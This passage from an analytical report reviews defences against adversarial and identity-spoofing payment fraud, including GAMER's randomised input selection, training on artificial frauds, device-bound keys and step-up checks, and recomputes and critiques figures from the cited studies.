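Suppose that faking an input costs *C* and raises the fraudster's average takings by Δ*U* if the bank uses that input. If the bank ignores it, he has spent *C* for nothing. When the bank uses the input with probability *p*, faking it gains him *p* × Δ*U* − *C* on average. The bank chooses *p* so that this gain is zero:

*p* = min(1, *C* / Δ*U*).

If faking an input costs more than it can earn, the bank can use that input all the time.

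Tan and colleagues illustrate this with a toy game. The bank has one number for each payment, which follows a normal distribution with a mean of −1 for honest payments and 1 for frauds, and a variance of 1.5 for both. Flagging everything above zero misses 20.7% of frauds. For $4, the fraudster can shift his number to a distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 2.5, and the bank then misses 37.6%. If the bank ignores this number and relies on other inputs, it misses 25% whatever he does. A fraud that gets through earns $50, which gives the fraudster these average profits:

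| | He fakes the input | He leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bank ignores the input | $8.50 | $12.50 |
| Bank uses the input | $14.80 | $10.36 |

If the bank always used the input, he would fake it and make $14.80. If the bank never used it, he would leave it alone and make $12.50. When the bank does use it, faking raises his takings by 14.80 + 4.00 − 10.36 = $8.44 before the $4 cost, so *p* = 4 / 8.44, or 47%. His profit is then $11.48 whether he fakes the input or not. (The paper prints 45% and $11.34, which don't quite balance its own table.)

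False alarms rise only from 20.7% to about 20.9% of honest payments. But the increase is this small only because the bank in the example has other inputs that are nearly as good. The payoffs also leave out honest customers, since the bank's only loss in the game is the fraudster's profit.

### Why fewer inputs might help

Tan and colleagues give a second argument for using fewer inputs, based on a causal diagram, which shows what influences what. Whether a payment is really fraudulent influences the training data, which in turn influence the classifier's decisions. This chain makes the decisions accurate. But the decisions also influence later payments, because a fraudster changes his inputs after the classifier blocks him.

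Later payments therefore have two causes, whether they are fraudulent and what the classifier decides. Statisticians call a variable with two causes a collider, and looking only at selected values of it can create a misleading correlation between the causes. If a college admits people for either grades or sport, the athletes among its students will tend to have lower grades, even if grades and athletic ability are unrelated among applicants. Similarly, fraudsters shape many of the later payments to get a "genuine" decision, so among the later payments the decisions no longer follow the pattern the classifier learned.

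The researchers attribute this to training data that contain too few falsified payments. They prove an upper limit on the share of possible payments that the data can cover:

coverage ≤ *N* × (ε / *L*)^*d*.

Here *N* is the number of training examples, *d* is the number of inputs, ε is the width that one example covers along each input, and *L* is the width of an input's range. If each example covers a tenth of each input's range, a million examples could cover every combination of values for six inputs, but at most 0.01% of the combinations for ten.

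This argument probably explains little of GAMER's success. On the firm's data, GAMER still used 65% to 90% of the 302 inputs at a time (roughly 200 to 270), which is far too many for good coverage. GAMER more likely helps by making the model depend less on the inputs that are easiest to fake. In one of the researchers' tests, a model gave a group of inputs less weight the less often they appeared in training.

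### Where the probabilities come from

Security experts at the firm sorted the 302 inputs into three groups by how hard they are to fake, and estimated a cost for each group relative to a $100 profit from a successful fraud. For the profit from faking a single input, the paper uses

Δ*U* = √(*B* × *C*),

where *B* is the attacker's budget. The square root comes from assuming that the expected profit, *B* × *p*, equals Δ*U*. Since *p* = *C* / Δ*U*, this means that Δ*U*² = *B* × *C*, and therefore *p* = √(*C* / *B*). With a budget of $100, the formula produces the published probabilities:

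| Inputs | Cost of faking | Profit from faking | Probability of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to fake | $81.00 | √8,100 = $90 | 81 / 90 = 0.90 |
| Medium | $72.25 | √7,225 = $85 | 72.25 / 85 = 0.85 |
| Easy to fake | $42.25 | √4,225 = $65 | 42.25 / 65 = 0.65 |

A flat profit of $100 for every input would have given 0.81, 0.72 and 0.42 instead.

The costs are the exact squares of 9, 8.5 and 6.5, which would be a strange coincidence for averages of several experts' estimates. The experts may have settled on the probabilities first. The exact values may not matter much, though, because in a simulation, cost estimates off by up to 300% lowered F1 by an average of only 6.5%.

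Market prices provide a rough check for one input, account age. Accounts about six months old sold for around $42 and new ones for $21, so a fraudster can buy six months of age for an extra $21. The formula would use account age 46% of the time with a $100 budget, less often than any of the experts' groups, and 14% of the time with a $1,000 budget. A bank can therefore rely less on attributes that are for sale when a theft is worth more.

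GAMER includes or leaves out each input independently, which is a weakness against identity spoofing. In the Italian feature list described earlier, nine inputs depend on the network address. If a bank used each with a probability of 0.65, it would leave out all nine for only about one payment in 12,700, so a copied address would still lower the score nearly always. The bank could avoid this by leaving out all the inputs from one source together.

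### Two models that check each other

Leaving out inputs loses information about ordinary payments, so GAMER runs two models. The Completer uses every input, and the Selector uses the random selection. If their scores for a payment differ by more than they did for 95% of the training payments, the system treats the payment as falsified and uses the Selector's result. Otherwise it uses the Completer's. A payment that the Completer flags stays flagged either way, because attackers falsify inputs to avoid being flagged.

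The combined system therefore flags everything the Completer flags, and sometimes more. It can catch extra frauds, but it can't raise fewer false alarms than the Completer alone. At the 95% level, the less informed Selector would decide up to 5,500 of the firm's 110,000 daily payments even on a day with no falsification. The paper reports F1 and AUC but no false positive rate, so readers can't tell how often the system would flag honest customers' payments.

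### Results on the firm's payments

Tan and colleagues trained two kinds of model, the neural network TabNet and the tree ensemble LightGBM, on payments from October and November 2022. They tested the models on payments from the following two months, which included the January attack. A payment counted as fraud if a user complained about it, and users complained about 200 to 300 payments a day.

| Model | AUC | F1 |
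|---|---|---|
| TabNet, no defence | 0.751 | 0.550 |
| TabNet, best of four adversarial training methods | 0.756 | 0.583 |
| TabNet, GAMER | 0.790 | 0.683 |
| LightGBM, no defence | 0.780 | 0.534 |
| LightGBM, GAMER | 0.808 | 0.666 |

Adversarial training means training a model on deliberately altered examples with their correct labels. It barely helped here, while GAMER raised F1 by about 24% with TabNet and 25% with LightGBM.

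The paper's summary gives a larger gain of 67.5%, from a day-by-day evaluation of LightGBM. Both figures can be right. Suppose the defense raises F1 from 0.60 to 0.70 on nine days, and from 0.10 to 0.60 on a tenth day when an attack has badly degraded the undefended model. The average of the ten daily percentage gains is 65%, because the gain on the tenth day is 500%. But average F1 rises only from 0.55 to 0.69, or about 25%. The smaller figure is the better guide to performance over the whole period, because the larger one mostly reflects how badly the undefended model did on its worst days.

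These were payments between businesses, and the paper describes fraudsters faking inputs such as account age and registered capital. Someone who buys an aged account looks respectable but doesn't copy a particular victim's device or address. The test shows that GAMER can help against real falsification, which few other studies have tested, but it doesn't measure identity spoofing as this report uses the term.

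The researchers also attacked a neural network on the IEEE-CIS data. AutoAttack combines several standard attacks, and Square Attack tries random changes without using the model's internals. The table shows F1 scores.

| Model | No attack | AutoAttack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.83 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Most resistant adversarial training method | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| GAMER | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.73 |

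Adversarial training made the model much harder to attack but lowered its F1 on unaltered payments by more than a quarter, whereas GAMER lowered it by about 3%. GAMER also added about 10% to training time, while the slowest adversarial methods took roughly eight times as long.

It is less clear how much of this comes from the game. Using the attacker's costs raised GAMER's F1 by up to 16% on IEEE-CIS but by less than 2% on the European card data, compared with a version that used every input half of the time. In both tests, GAMER had the attacker's true costs.

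The firm also deployed GAMER. Fraudsters' estimated costs then rose by about 20%, and daily attack attempts fell by 10% to 20%. According to Tan and colleagues, regulatory data confirm that attackers moved to other payment platforms. The firm benefited, but some of the losses it avoided probably shifted to those platforms.

### Training on frauds that imitate customers

A bank can also train its classifier on artificial frauds. Paladini and colleagues start with a genuine payment, keep its amount and time, and replace the recipient, network address and session with other values. If the current model classifies the result as genuine, they label it as fraud, replace the original with it in the training data, and retrain the model. These artificial frauds made up 10% to 50% of the training frauds, depending on the model.

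According to the paper's introduction, this reduced the stolen sum by 32% to 96% when the attacker had limited knowledge of the system. But in the detailed results, the 32% is an increase, for the active-learning system against a cautious attacker. The averages over all three attack strategies are more reliable. Each attack had 30 victims, and the sums are for an attacker who knows nothing about the detector.

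| Detector | Stolen, no defence | Stolen, with defence | Change | Change if he knows the inputs | Change if he knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | €52,800 | €49,500 | −6% | −56% | −24% |
| Logistic regression | €256,500 | €63,000 | −75% | −72% | −56% |
| Neural network | €266,800 | €113,900 | −57% | −65% | −35% |
| Random forest | €54,700 | €3,800 | −93% | −83% | −70% |
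| Support vector machine | €290,800 | €25,000 | −91% | −86% | −73% |
| XGBoost | €186,700 | €1,300 | −99% | −100% | −76% |

False positives rose by 13% to 83%, depending on the model. For a model that wrongly flags 5% of genuine payments, as XGBoost did, that is roughly 670 to 4,100 more false alarms per 100,000 genuine payments. The study doesn't compare the defended models with undefended ones set to raise the same number of false alarms, so part of the improvement may come from flagging more payments.

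This defence may even make identity spoofing easier. Every artificial fraud has the customer's usual amount and time but somebody else's connection, so the model learns to treat an unfamiliar connection as the main sign of fraud. A thief who copies the customer's connection removes that sign. The bank could also create artificial frauds that keep the customer's connection and change only the recipient, but those would look the same as a customer paying her plumber for the first time. Training on many of them would teach the model to flag those genuine payments too.

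Ordinary adversarial training gave little protection against this attack. In the neural network, it increased the amount stolen by 13% when the attacker knew nothing and reduced it by 4% to 6% when the attacker knew more. This training uses small shifts in the computed inputs, whereas the attacker submits whole payments.

Training a classifier on simulated attacks works better when they resemble the real ones. Zeng and colleagues trained a neural network on the same kind of small input shifts they tested it with, and its PR-AUC under attack rose from 0.412 to 0.453 on IEEE-CIS and from 0.105 to 0.316 on the loan data. Kireev and colleagues limit the simulated attacks by what they would cost a fraudster. Zeng and colleagues also tried clipping extreme input values before scoring, which lowered the IEEE-CIS result to 0.367. Clipping is unlikely to stop a spoofer, because the customer's device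 and address, which the spoofer copies, aren't extreme values.

### Dropping attributes that are easy to copy

The simplest response is to remove easily copied attributes from the classifier. Allagan and colleagues tried something similar with phishing sites, reducing 30 inputs to eight that were mostly slow or difficult to change, such as a domain's age. XGBoost's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 90.4%, yet the median effort needed to fool it stayed the same. The eight inputs still included the site's security certificate, which anyone can get free within a day, and nearly every successful attack began by changing it.

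The restriction helped only when the researchers also assumed that an attacker couldn't make the slow inputs look fully legitimate in time. Under that assumption, between 17% and 19% of the phishing sites could not evade the three tree-based detectors, but every site could still evade logistic regression.

A bank that ignores identity can stop many honest payments. Suppose that 10% of honest payments are large and 10% go to a new recipient, compared with 60% and 40% of frauds, which gives the ratios of 6 and 4 from the earlier invented example. Suppose also that the two signs are independent within each group. If the bank flagged every large payment to a new recipient, it would catch 120 of 500 frauds and stop 995 of 99,500 honest payments. Most of those 995 payments would have passed if the bank had considered the customers' familiar devices and addresses.

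Removing attributes also lets careless fraudsters through. Many fraudsters still use their own devices, and a classifier that ignores device attributes can't use those devices to identify them.

### Keys and extra checks

A device-bound key is a hardware key like the one in a chip card, but stored in the customer's phone. It works independently of the fraud score, so a thief who has copied only the customer's browser details can't get past it, even if the classifier scores the payment as genuine.

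In the EU, a device-bound key can be one of the two proofs required for strong customer authentication. The EBA (2025) says that strong authentication remains effective against the kinds of fraud it was designed to prevent, especially for card payments. Plenitude Consulting's *EBA and ECB Release Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) likewise describes card payments as far less vulnerable when firms apply strong authentication. These findings cover all accepted methods together, so they don't show how much better a device-bound key is than, say, a code sent by text message.

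The rules also allow exemptions. A&O Shearman's *Key takeaways from the EBA and ECB joint 2025 report* suggests that fraudsters may be exploiting them, although it infers this only from the large number of fraudulent card payments. One exemption covers payments that the firm's own risk analysis rates as low-risk, within limits on the amount and the firm's fraud rate. If that analysis relies on familiar devices and addresses, a fraudster who spoofs them could also skip the extra check.

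Step-up authentication has the same problem. The bank asks for further proof only when a payment looks risky, for example when its score passes 5%. In the earlier example, the fully spoofed payment scored 0.54%, so the bank would not ask the thief for further proof.

A better trigger is something the thief can't easily avoid, such as a new recipient. With the figures above, the bank would check 200 of the 500 frauds, whatever device they came from, but it would also interrupt 9,950 honest payments. If one in fifty of those honest customers gave up or failed the check, about 200 honest payments wouldn't go through.

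### Malware and scams

Malware on the victim's device and scams leave the identity attributes genuine, which undermines several of these defences.

| Defence | Copied profile on another device | Malware on the victim's device | Scam in which the customer pays | Cost to honest customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAMER | May help | Probably little help | Probably little help | More false alarms, number unknown |
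| Artificial frauds with unfamiliar connections | May backfire | Probably little help | Probably little help | 13% to 83% more false positives |
| Dropping copyable attributes | Helps if no easy ones remain | Helps if the payload looks suspicious | Helps if the payload looks suspicious | Unusual honest payments raise alarms |
| Device-bound key | Strong, unless the thief registers his own device | Fails if the malware can obtain an approval | No help | Setup, and lost or replaced phones |
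| Extra check for new recipients | Helps if he can't answer | Helps if a second, clean device shows the recipient | Only a warning could help | Interruptions and abandoned payments |

GAMER checks whether two models disagree, as they should when someone has faked some of the inputs. When malware makes a payment from the customer's laptop, the device and address are real, so there is no particular reason for the two scores to differ. The artificial frauds of Paladini and colleagues don't cover this case either, because the simulated thief always pays from his own connection.

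An extra check can stop malware from redirecting a payment if the check shows the customer where the money is going. EU rules generally tie the approval of an online payment to a specific amount and recipient. If a customer makes a payment on an infected laptop but approves it on an uninfected phone, she can notice on the phone's screen that the recipient is wrong. If the malware controls the phone too, it may be able to change what she sees or approve the payment itself.

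No form of authentication exposes a scam in which the real customer approves the payment. In the UK, these scams cost £316 million in the first half of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier, according to Business Quarter. That was 48% of all payment fraud losses. In the European Economic Area, manipulation of the payer accounted for more than half of credit-transfer fraud by value, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025).

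Who pays for fraud losses affects how hard firms try to prevent them. Customers bore around 85% of credit-transfer fraud losses in 2024, largely because of scams, according to FinTech Global's *Payment fraud hits €4.2bn as criminals adapt to SCA*. A bank that weighs the cost of a defence only against its own losses will therefore spend less on protecting transfers than the total losses would justify.

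Checks on the receiving account, such as looking for fraud markers, are the most promising addition because they apply equally to spoofing, malware and scams. But fraudsters can switch to accounts that nobody has reported yet.

### Retesting against an attacker who knows the defence

After adding a defence, a bank should repeat the paired test at the same false positive rate as before, with an attacker who knows about the defence. It should also repeat the malware version of the test.

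Paladini and colleagues tested an attacker who knew everything about the detector and its training. He still stole an average of €102,400 from customers protected by XGBoost, compared with €1,300 for the attacker who knew nothing. But he chose his amounts and times by the same rules as before, and the researchers leave attackers who adapt their methods to the defence for future work.

To beat GAMER, such an attacker would test versions of a payment against many random selections of inputs, keep the one that passed most often, and make sure that the two models gave it similar scores. If the system makes a new selection for each payment, he might even succeed by resending a declined payment. Tan and colleagues describe no attack aimed at the comparison between the models. The general-purpose attacks already succeeded 41% and 28% of the time on IEEE-CIS.

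When a key is bound to the customer's device, an attacker will probably target the process for registering a new phone. In the Federal Reserve's account takeover case, the thief changed the phone number on file and then confirmed his own transfer. A tester should therefore start with a stolen password and access to the customer's mailbox, and try to register a second phone in her name.
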